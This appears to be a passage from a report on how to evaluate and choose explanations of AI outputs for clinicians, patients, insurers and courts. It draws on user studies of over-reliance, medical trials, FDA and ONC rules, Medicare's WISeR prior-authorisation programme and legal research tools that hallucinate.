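A deployer that produces too many explanations to judge one by one can automate the judging. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to score explanations using their measured faithfulness and stability and human judgements. The system withholds any explanation that scores below a threshold, along with the prediction it explains. The deployer can set the threshold by how many cases staff can handle unaided. If clinicians have time to read 20 of 400 letters without help, the system withholds the lowest-scoring 5%. The deployer can also set it to withhold the share of explanations that reviewers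 judged poor in a sample.

The model's confidence is a bad substitute for such a score. On sleep-stage data, confidence ranked a good explanation above a poor one only 24% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the trained classifier did so 77% of the time. The test used simple models for tabular data and simulated human judgements, so a hospital would need labels from its own clinicians.

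It makes sense to withhold the prediction as well as the explanation when the output is a recommendation that someone might follow without checking. For referrals, the hospital could hide the model's mark and have a clinician read the letter unaided, since dropping the letter from the queue could delay an urgent case. The hospital should also record why each explanation failed. Failures with no common pattern suggest that the explanation method is noisy, but if most of the failed letters mention morning appointments, the quality manager should investigate the model.

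## Testing whether people decide better with the explanation

An explanation can pass every check on the model and still lead a cardiologist to a worse decision. Suppose a letter reports chest pain on exertion and a family history, but also a recent scan that found clear coronary arteries. The model does not use the scan result and marks the letter urgent. A faithful explanation lists the pain and the family history, because the model relied on those. One cardiologist might find these reasons convincing and accept the mark, while another might notice that the scan is missing from the list and overrule it. Sun defines an explanation's utility as how far it helps people achieve their goal. Utility can only be tested on people.

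### Designing the test

The hospital needs old letters for which it knows the right answer, for example because specialists have reviewed them alongside the patients' later results. It then randomly assigns clinicians to judge whether each letter is urgent from the letter alone, the letter with the model's mark, or the letter with both the mark and the explanation. Without a group that sees the mark but not the explanation, the hospital might credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the mark.

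The test must include letters that the model got wrong. Otherwise, an explanation that persuaded people to accept everything would look perfect. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. As rates, these are

over-reliance = (wrong outputs that people accept) / (all wrong outputs)

under-reliance = (correct outputs that people reject) / (all correct outputs)

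Here is an invented result with 100 decisions in each condition. The model's mark was wrong in half of them.

| What clinicians saw | Agreed with correct marks | Agreed with wrong marks | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 33 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 50% | 66% |
| Letter and mark | 38 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 58% | 68% |
| Letter, mark and explanation | 44 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 70% | 68% |

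The first row shows how often clinicians matched a mark they hadn't seen. Adding the explanation raised agreement by 12 percentage points but left accuracy unchanged, because a rise in over-reliance from 40% to 52% offset a fall in under-reliance from 24% to 12%.

They cancel only because half the marks were wrong. If a is the share of correct marks in real use, then

accuracy = a(1 − under-reliance) + (1 − a)(1 − over-reliance)

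For a model that is right 90% of the time, the same explanation would raise clinicians' accuracy from 74% to 84%. However, always following the model would give 90%, and clinicians would miss more of its mistakes with the explanation than without it. If those mistakes include urgent letters marked routine, the hospital may prefer that clinicians agree with the model less often. The rates may also change in real use, because people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one.

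### How explanations affect reliance

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI model answered every question and was wrong half the time. Its answers came with a paragraph of supporting details, links to sources, both or neither. The last column averages participants' accuracy over the model's correct and wrong answers.

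| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was correct | Agreed when it was wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why participants agreed with wrong answers so often. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both correct and wrong answers, whereas sources alone made them better at telling the two apart. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which a deployer can't take for granted. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source.

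People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation visibly contradicted itself, as three of the twelve did. One answered yes to the Brazil question and then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the three answers that had contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the nine that had consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident in only three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

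These explanations were justifications, but in an earlier study with 16 people using ChatGPT, nine thought such text was a somewhat faithful account of how ChatGPT had reached its answer.

Explanations do not always increase over-reliance. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people eight AI verdicts each on claims from fact-checking websites and asked them to either use each verdict or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong. People used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when they saw an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and 35.5% when they saw neither. These differences could be due to chance. People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none.

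The likely reason is that everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window, and 64% of people opened both for every claim. That figure was 83% without a written explanation and 55% to 57% with one, so explanations partly replaced checking. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't prove that access to them prevented over-reliance, but it suggests putting the evidence next to the explanation instead of behind a link.

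The clearest positive result comes from questions used in law school admissions tests. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's accuracy from 48.5% with the AI's prediction alone to 72.5%. Agreement with correct predictions rose from 62.5% to 89.2%, and recovery from wrong ones from 27.5% to 47.5%. The explanations may have exposed errors as well as supported correct answers because such questions usually contain everything a reader needs to check the argument. Readers can't check an explanation this way when it depends on a fact they don't know, such as the population of Brazil.

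An explanation can be more persuasive without helping people decide better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and average accuracy did not improve. Explanations may also fail to overcome distrust. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which people continued to reject correct advice even when it was explained.

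Few experiments compare families of explanation on the same task. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes one from 2023, in which Valerie Chen and colleagues compared attributions with similar cases on a table of personal data and on short biographies. Only the similar cases improved people's overall performance. The paper also describes a study in which people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol. They were right 63.6% of the time after training with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither. Neither experiment tested explanations of a language model's output, so they are weak grounds for choosing a family of explanation for referral letters.

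### Why confidence and ratings are poor substitutes

A deployer may be tempted to ask people whether the explanation helped instead of testing their decisions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, then predicted its answer to a related one and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They did this first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it. The related questions came from altering each of 50 original questions in seven ways.

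| How the researchers made the related question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 rewrote it | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 rewrote it | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 rewrote it | 58% | 58% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term ("car" with "sports car") | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a quantity ("all birds" to "some birds") | 82% | 84% |
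| All types | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose by only two percentage points. With 100 questions of each type, even the largest gain, six points, could be due to chance. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing each question a second time. This can't be ruled out because no group took a second look without an explanation.

The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helps when it gives them a rule for predicting GPT-4's next answer. One explanation mentioned that free school lunches go to eligible students, and a volunteer used this rule to predict whether GPT-4 would say that all students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, from which a volunteer wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The comparison sounded relevant but did not determine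 GPT-4's answer about police work.

Ratings can be even further removed from decisions, and in the house-price experiment they missed the benefit of the step-by-step path. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, showed 166 online shoppers six product reviews that an AI had classified as real or fake. Each review came with a written explanation and a version with important words highlighted, and people rated which was better. They preferred the written explanation on all six measures. The effect sizes, which are average preferences divided by their standard deviations, were:

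| Measure | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Understandability | 1.29 |
| Satisfaction | 1.27 |
| Trust | 1.19 |
| Decision support | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.03 |
| Mental effort (less for written explanations) | 0.66 |

The effects are large, but the study measured ratings, not whether people made correct decisions. "Decision support" was a rating of statements such as "The explanation helped me make a better decision." The AI had classified every review correctly, so the study couldn't show whether people would also accept a well-written explanation of a mistake. This matters because the written explanations were generated with instructions to be "convincing" and "trustworthy". The highlighted words also came from a different classifier. Ratings of satisfaction and understandability had an estimated correlation of 0.99, so the separate measures probably reflect one general impression.

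Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the explanations people prefer also help them decide better. They asked 1,277 people to judge whether short social media posts came from a person or an AI. Most saw a few hints about what to look for, with no verdict. Accuracy was 50.2% without hints and 51.2% with hints from an ordinary model. With hints from a model trained on 18,891 human choices between pairs of hints, accuracy was no higher than 55.2%. It reached 63.8% with hints from a model trained to lead people to correct decisions.

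The less useful hints often suggested the wrong kind of author. For an AI-written post that included the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too", a hint could draw attention to the informal, emotional words, which suggest a human author, or to the neat balance between them, which suggests an AI. Hints from the most successful model suggested an AI author for 81.4% of AI-written posts, compared with less than 40% for every other model. The experiment didn't measure over-reliance, because people had no AI verdict to accept or reject.

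### Replacing participants with models

Kenny and colleagues propose using language models as simulated participants to compare explanations. They adapted five human studies and ran them on 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. They looked mainly at whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people did, because a model can have the wrong accuracy and still get the order right. If μ is the human average for an explanation and ε is the model's error in reproducing it, explanations i and j are sure to stay in order when

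|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

Two badly calibrated thermometers, one in each of two rooms, can likewise show which room is warmer if their errors differ by less than the room temperatures do.

Over the five studies, the average rank correlation between models and people was 0.65. On reliance it was 0.67, which is less impressive than it sounds because that test had only three conditions. A model that swapped two adjacent conditions would score 0.5, and one that ranked them at random would score at least 0.5 half the time. Nine of the 14 models scored exactly 0.5.

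The method was also weak on text classification, which is the hospital's task. The models classified biographies so well unaided that explanations could add little, and Kenny and colleagues left that test out of their main results. Shu and colleagues had a similar problem. A model playing a participant identified the author correctly 76.4% of the time, while people given the same hints did so 51.3% of the time. When the hints came from training on simulated decisions instead of human ones, people were right only 55.2% of the time.

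In the GPT-4 prediction study, judging models gained about 15 to 30 percentage points on average from explanations, far more than the two points people gained. On the questions that people also answered, a judging model's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Kenny and colleagues say that simulation should complement user testing, not replace it. A deployer could use simulation to narrow ten possible layouts to three, but the hospital would learn little from it about how often its clinicians accept wrong marks.

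### Testing with little time

A hospital that has already decided to use the model can drop the group that sees only the letter. It should keep the comparison between the mark alone and the mark with its explanation, and concentrate on wrong marks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in over-reliance from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of decisions about wrong marks it needs in each condition is about

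n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Over-reliance rises from 40% to | Decisions about wrong marks, per condition |
|---|---|
| 60% | 95 |
| 52% | 267 |
| 45% | 1,531 |

Twelve clinicians could provide 96 decisions per condition if each judged eight wrongly marked letters with explanations and eight without. Half the clinicians should see explanations for the first eight of these letters and half for the other eight, so that differences between letters even out. Adding 16 correctly marked letters brings each person's total to 32, which takes about an hour at two minutes per letter. If the model is wrong on one letter in ten, the hospital has to review about 160 old letters to find 16 errors. These errors should include both urgent letters marked routine and routine letters marked urgent.

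Such a test would detect only a large effect. The formula also assumes independent decisions, but decisions by the same person or about the same letter tend to be alike, so 95 is a minimum. Kim and colleagues collected 616 decisions about wrong answers with explanations and 616 without. That is roughly enough to detect the rise of nearly seven percentage points they found when they combined answers with and without sources.

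If the hospital has only an afternoon, it can ask three clinicians to think aloud while they judge ten wrong marks. This may reveal that they misread the explanation or never look at it. After three sessions like this, Warren and colleagues noticed that people were reading the evidence and ignoring the AI, so they redesigned their task. A test this small can't prove safety, because someone who rejects all ten wrong marks could still have a true over-reliance rate as high as 26%.

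If the explanation increases over-reliance, the hospital could have clinicians record their own decision before they see the mark. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that designs that make people deliberate can reduce over-reliance but may get worse ratings. The hospital should expect some complaints and base its decision about keeping the design on how many wrong marks clinicians still accept.

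## Choosing explanations for healthcare

A clinician, a patient, a hospital's safety team and someone whose insurer has refused to pay may all ask about the same model, but they have different decisions to make. The table gives an explanation to start with for each.

| Recipient | Decision | What to provide | Why other explanations serve worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician at the bedside | Accept, investigate or reject a suggestion | Attribution linked to the record, a guideline and one tested counterfactual | A self-explanation takes longer to check, and similar cases can hide what differs |
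| Patient | Consent to a test or treatment | The clinician's reasons in plain words, and the part AI played | Scores don't help her weigh risks, and old cases may expose other patients |
| Purchasing or safety team | Buy, keep, repair or withdraw the system | Documentation and test results, then attributions and training examples for repeated errors | One explained output doesn't give an error rate |
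| Patient or doctor refused cover | Appeal or send more evidence | The coverage rule and a counterfactual | An attribution doesn't show what would have secured approval |

### One suggested diagnosis at the bedside

Suppose a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with breathlessness and a sharp pain when she breathes in. Her notes also mention a swollen left calf, a knee replacement three weeks ago, a temperature of 38.1 °C and crackles at the base of one lung. The hospital's model suggests a pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lung. The hospital runs the notes 50 times, then alters them and runs each version another 50 times:

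| Notes given to the model | Runs that suggest embolism |
|---|---|
| Original | 40 of 50 |
| Without the swollen calf | 14 of 50 |
| Without the knee replacement | 27 of 50 |
| Without the temperature and crackles | 49 of 50 |
| "Both calves normal" in place of the swollen calf | 9 of 50 |

These 250 calls would cost about $6 at the earlier price. The display highlights the calf and the operation as findings that favoured embolism, and marks the temperature and crackles in another colour because they counted against it. Each highlight opens the original note with its date and author. Below the highlights, the display tells the doctor that in tests with normal calves, the model usually suggests pneumonia instead.

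The display also links to a guideline that uses the Wells score, a standard checklist for suspected embolism. The score gives 3 points for signs of a clot in the leg and 1.5 for surgery in the past four weeks. A total above 4 means embolism is likely enough for an immediate scan, and this patient already has 4.5. The doctor can calculate the score from the notes without trusting the model.

All three parts of the display can be accurate and still mislead her. Doctors often copy text from one day's note into the next, so the sentence about the calf may date from the week after the operation. If the swelling has since gone, the highlight is still faithful, because the model relied on that sentence. The doctor will find the mistake only if she checks when the sentence was first written or examines the leg.

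The model's suggestion can also influence the guideline's Wells score, which gives another 3 points if the doctor thinks embolism is at least as likely as any other diagnosis. Without the outdated swelling, the patient has only 1.5 points, so a blood test should come first. But if the suggestion persuades the doctor to add the 3 points, the total returns to 4.5 and the guideline appears to confirm the model. She should therefore fill in the score before she sees the suggestion.

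The counterfactual could lead a doctor to conclude that a patient with normal calves doesn't have an embolism, but many patients with embolism have no signs in the leg. The counterfactual shows what would change this model's suggestion, which may not be a reason for a doctor to change hers. It should be labeled "What would have changed the model's suggestion" to make that clear.

An explanation written by the model would probably mention the same calf and operation, but the doctor would have to find each claim in the notes herself. Three past cases of embolism after surgery would look convincing whether or not the calf was still swollen. A doctor with more time could click a button to see either type of explanation.

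### What trials with clinicians have found

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without a model or with one of three kinds of output: a diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step reasoning worked best, raising accuracy by 12.2% compared with no model. This supports giving clinicians an explanation they can follow, but an average over all cases doesn't show how well they diagnose when the model is wrong.

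Access to a model can help doctors even when nobody has designed its explanations. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients in five written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only the usual resources. They also took about two minutes longer per case, which an emergency department may not be able to spare.

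Errors in the advice can reverse the benefit. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 44 doctors trained in the use of AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9% for the others, so their training was evidently not enough to protect them.

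The best test of whether explanations help clinicians catch errors used an image model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, showed 457 clinicians written cases with chest X-rays. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps over the X-ray.

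| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model's prediction | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model's prediction and heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model's prediction | −11.3 points |
| Biased model's prediction and heat map | −9.1 points |

The biased models' heat maps often highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis, but this did not reliably alert clinicians. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Highlighted text may be easier to question than a coloured patch on an X-ray, because a doctor can read "left calf swollen" and examine the leg. Confirming this would require a test like the one in the previous section, with wrong suggestions included.

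### Can medical models propose counterfactuals themselves?

The hospital edited the notes itself. Asking the model what would have changed its diagnosis would be easier, but the results on medical questions are as discouraging as the earlier ones on income and house prices. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions from a US medical licensing exam. After answering each question, the model had to make the smallest realistic change that would make a specified other option correct, then answer the changed question. An attempt was valid if the model switched to that option and an automatic judge accepted the change as small and plausible. Only 228 of 900 attempts were valid.

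| Model | Correct answers | Valid counterfactuals | Answer changed after adding race and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% | 16.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% | 30.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% | 48.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% | 59.3% |

In one valid attempt, MedGemma doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. GPT-4o mini failed on a young man with inflamed patches in his bowel when it changed him to a woman but gave the same answer as before. Of the 672 failures, 385 were edits that likewise did not change the answer. In 175 others the model changed too much, and in 104 it restated the target answer instead of changing the clinical facts.

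Purkayastha and colleagues set a harder test than a doctor needs. The target was always the first option that differed from the model's answer, and for some questions no small edit could make that option correct. A doctor usually wants to know what would have led to any other diagnosis. Still, DeepSeek answered more than four in five questions correctly but produced a valid change for one in ten, so counterfactuals need testing even when a model has a high exam score.

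The last column of the table comes from a second test, in which the researchers put a sentence such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before each question. They used six combinations of race and sex. The answer differed from the original in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. (The models' figures average 36%, apparently because they count every question on which at least one of the six sentences changed the answer.)

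These figures are poor estimates of racial or sexual bias. The added sentence could give the patient's age as 45 even when the question gave a different age, as in "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". Such muddled wording might well change a model's answer. The models also sampled their answers with some randomness, and the comparison doesn't separate chance changes from the effect of the added sentence.

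GPT-4o mini also checked the explanations for stereotypes and flagged 3,128 explanations. In one case, MedGemma had changed its diagnosis from one cause of double vision to a tumour, and GPT-4o mini flagged the new diagnosis itself as a possible sign of stereotyping. No clinician reviewed the flags. They are useful for choosing which explanations a clinician should read first, as Purkayastha and colleagues suggest, but not for estimating how common stereotypes are.

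A hospital can run a cleaner version of this test on its own notes by changing the patient's recorded ethnicity, keeping the age and every clinical fact the same, and running the unchanged notes twice as a control. If the suggestion differs in 15% of pairs with a changed ethnicity and in 12% of pairs with identical notes, only about three percentage points could be due to the change. Changing the recorded sex needs more care because some diagnoses depend on it.

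### When US law treats the software as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must use medical information about a patient or general medical knowledge, and it must support a health professional's decision. Finally, it must let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

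In the fourth condition, "basis" does not mean the model's computation. The FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which the agency revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language description of the software's purpose, inputs, logic and validation, along with the patient information behind the recommendation. It does not prescribe attribution or any other family of explanation methods. In the report's terms, this means documentation and enough material to justify the recommendation.

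The doctor can review the dated notes and the Wells score for the woman with chest pain. A fluent self-explanation is less useful because the doctor can't tell from it whether the model used those facts. The exemption still probably wouldn't cover this use, because the FDA regards independent review as unrealistic for urgent decisions, and a suspected embolism is urgent. Software that sorts routine referrals is more likely to qualify, but not if it gives its recommendations directly to patients, since the exemption covers only software for health professionals.

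The revised guidance also relaxes the FDA's approach to software that gives a single recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that gives a single diagnosis for breathlessness, fever and a swollen calf would rarely qualify, because at least two diagnoses, pneumonia and embolism, are reasonable. There is therefore a legal as well as a medical reason to show both.

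### What the patient needs before consenting

To decide whether to have the scan, the patient needs to know why the doctor recommends it, its risks (including radiation and the injected dye), the alternatives, and what might happen if she refuses. A natural-language explanation suits her best, and the doctor should give it, because the doctor can answer follow-up questions and takes responsibility for the advice.

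If patients question the model directly, two with the same notes might receive different accounts of the same risk. Atakishiyev and colleagues point out that language models can shift their outputs with a user's apparent age, culture or emotional state. It is worth adapting plain language to the reader, but the risks and alternatives should stay fixed in text that a clinician has approved.

People disagree more about whether she also needs an explanation of the model. One proposal is to disclose the AI's role without a technical explanation. The doctor might tell her: "A computer program read your notes and suggested a clot. I've examined you and I agree that we should check. The program is sometimes wrong, which is one reason for doing the scan."

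The argument for this proposal is that consent has never depended on knowing how medical tools work. People agree to scans without learning how software turns the measurements into a picture. Most patients couldn't use a list of sentence scores to decide anything, and a technical explanation may distract them from the risks of the procedure. Disclosure is also easy enough for a hospital to do every time.

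The objection is that a bare statement may give the patient nothing to act on. If she would prefer a doctor to read her notes without AI, she needs to know whether that is possible. If the hospital knows that the model misses more embolisms in people like her, she would reasonably want to know that too, and a general remark about errors would hide it. Disclosure should cover the AI's role, who checked its output, any available alternative, and known weaknesses that apply to her. She can then ask for more detail. None of this requires an attribution, though the hospital should be able to produce one if she later complains that the model misread her notes.

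### Validation or explanation: what a hospital should buy

A purchasing team has to judge thousands of future outputs, most of which will come without an explanation. London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine should value accuracy shown in careful tests over explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium although its mechanism is still uncertain, because they have evidence that the drugs work. Medicine has also adopted treatments because the theory behind them was persuasive, and trials later showed that they did not work.

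*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) also objects to the methods themselves. A heat map may show that a model used one part of a lung without showing what it found there. The doctor then assumes that the model found something that makes medical sense, and is reassured. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough validation, including on patients from other hospitals, instead of explanations of individual decisions. They accept that explanation methods can help developers and auditors look for faults in a model.

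That last concession narrows the dispute. The faulty referral model could have done very well in validation at the original hospital, because the form for urgent cases there asked about appointment times. Deleting the mention of mornings would reveal the fault before the model was used at a hospital with a different form. Ghassemi and colleagues would accept that use, but they would object to showing each cardiologist a highlight and relying on her to notice the fault.

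The comparison with aspirin also has limits. Aspirin doesn't change, but a vendor can replace a hosted model and a hospital can rewrite the model's instructions, so a trial of last year's system may not apply to this year's. A person who has been refused treatment also can't tell from the system's average accuracy whether it got her own record wrong, so high accuracy doesn't replace her right to object.

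London and Ghassemi seem right about what hospitals should buy. A hospital should not accept good explanations in place of evidence that patients do at least as well with the system as without it. The trial should include the explanations, because they change what clinicians do, so a trial of the diagnosis alone does not test the product the vendor is selling.

Local checks need enough patients to be informative. Suppose the hospital runs the model on old notes from 60 patients with confirmed embolism and the model misses none. The 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is still about 5%, because a model that misses 5% of cases has a 0.95⁶⁰ chance, or roughly 1 in 22, of getting all 60 right. With 300 patients and no misses, the limit falls to about 1%. When the model does miss cases, attribution can show whether the misses share a cause, and if the hospital trained the model on its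 own notes, influence methods can help find the training examples responsible.

### The end of the federal "model card"

US hospitals will soon have less documentation to work with. Most of them use record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department. In 2024, the HTI-1 rule added requirements for "predictive decision support". The definition, quoted in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), covers technology that learns relationships from training data and is meant to support decisions, which is broad enough to include a language model that suggests diagnoses.

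From January 2025, certified software that supplied such a tool had to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. The list, which people often call a model card, documented the tool but did not explain why it flagged a particular patient.

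ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule known as HTI-5, ends the requirement. GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, lists its publication date as 28 October 2026 and its main effective date as 28 December 2026 (Federal Register document 2026-21943). Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that certification will also no longer require developers to manage the risks of these tools, including by monitoring for declines in performance. The estimated $1.55 billion saving covers the whole rule, which drops 14 certification criteria, so only part of it comes from the model card.

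ONC gave its reasons for the proposed change in the Federal Register (2025). Software developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one. It had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better choices of sepsis software, but had found no sign of them. Developers of certified software also complained that competitors outside the programme faced no such duties. The proposal also cited a 2025 presidential order on removing barriers to AI.

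The point about clinicians is convincing, because a doctor treating breathlessness has no use for a description of the training data. The lack of public evidence is weaker support, since the attributes had been available for less than a year and hospitals rarely publish which pages their staff open. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some commenters pointed out that ONC had overlooked other readers, such as the teams that buy software and monitor its safety. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but decided that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. However, many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's device review, so the discrimination rule may be the only one of the two that covers them.

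A hospital can still ask for the same information in its purchase contract. The contract should require updated attributes with every new version of the model, results for relevant groups of patients, and notice before the vendor changes anything. Someone at the hospital also has to take over the monitoring. A small hospital may struggle to get these terms from a large vendor, which is the strongest practical argument for having kept a federal minimum.

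### Contesting a refusal of cover

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began a trial called WISeR in six states in January 2026. If doctors there want assurance that Medicare will pay for any of 13 services, they must request approval in advance. Private companies use AI to assess the requests, and a qualified clinician is supposed to review every refusal. In March, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the agency that runs Medicare to obtain records, and it has since published two sets.

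EFF's account of the first set doesn't identify the systems as language models. EFF writes that little is known about them, and it had earlier said the same about their training data. The records are therefore evidence about how an insurer can use AI in refusals, but they don't show whether a language model's explanations helped or misled anyone.

The documents do show why an explanation of a refusal has to cover more than the model. The vendors were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. According to another document, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, told the agency shortly before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. An attribution could not explain those approvals, because no model would have made them. A patient who has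 been waiting for weeks needs a dated log of who has her file.

The vendors earn fees for refusals that survive appeal, up to 20% of the savings according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, while poor quality scores reduce their payments by only 5% to 10%. A vendor with that incentive should not be the only source of the explanation. Citing the second set of records, Nonalgorithmic reports that the agency sent unannounced compliance demands to four of the six vendors over late decisions and apparently inaccurate refusals, among other things.

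Nonalgorithmic also reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that 84% were approved after human review. If reviewers only overturned refusals, they reversed 22 of every 38 refusals, or 58%. Crowell & Moring describe the same two figures as allegations in EFF's lawsuit, so they predate the records released in October and deserve some caution. If they are right, human review changed many decisions, and a patient would have good reason to ask whether a clinician had really reviewed her refusal.

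Suppose a doctor asks for approval to repair a patient's fractured vertebra, and the insurer refuses. The most useful explanation starts with the coverage rule and why the request failed it. The insurer pays only if a scan shows a recent fracture, and it found no scan from the past three months in the file. The explanation then gives the counterfactual, "We would have approved this request if it had included a recent scan showing the fracture." The doctor can then send the scan or point out where it already appears in the file.

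The insurer has to test that sentence on the whole process. It should add a suitable scan report, run the model again and have a reviewer decide the altered request without seeing the first decision. If the model changes its recommendation but the reviewer still refuses, the counterfactual is invalid, because the patient still wouldn't get approval. A search might also find that the model recommends approval when the doctor writes "severe pain" instead of "pain". Suggesting that wording to the next applicant would be poor advice, but the result is strong evidence for an appeal if the coverage rule doesn't mention severity.

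Similar cases are less helpful here because another patient's approval may have rested on facts that the insurer can't disclose, and the appellant can't check the comparison. A self-explanation is riskier, since the model can generate a plausible medical reason for a refusal that actually resulted from a missing page. The insurer should instead give the appellant separate, timestamped entries for the model's recommendation and the reviewer's decision, each with its reason.

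## Choosing explanations for legal work and the courts

A judge's decision must rest on legally valid reasons, and the losing side can appeal if it doesn't. An account of what caused a model's output is not a legal reason, even if it is accurate. Suppose a judge asks a model to draft a decision on whether a landlord may evict a tenant, and an attribution shows that the draft depended mainly on a letter about unpaid rent. The judge must still check whether the lease and the housing statute allow eviction for those arrears. If the attribution points to the tenant's nationality instead, the judge should discard the draft, but the eviction might still be lawful on other grounds.

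Legal work relies more on justification than hospital work does. The causes of an output matter mainly when someone suspects it is biased or unreliable.

### Authority that exists, is current and supports the point

A lawyer who cites a case needs it to exist, to be good law in the right court, and to support the point she is making. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 questions to three commercial legal research tools that search a database before they answer. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. In one response, Lexis+ AI applied a test for abortion laws from a Supreme Court case that the Court had overruled in 2022. Checking that the case existed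 would not have caught this error.

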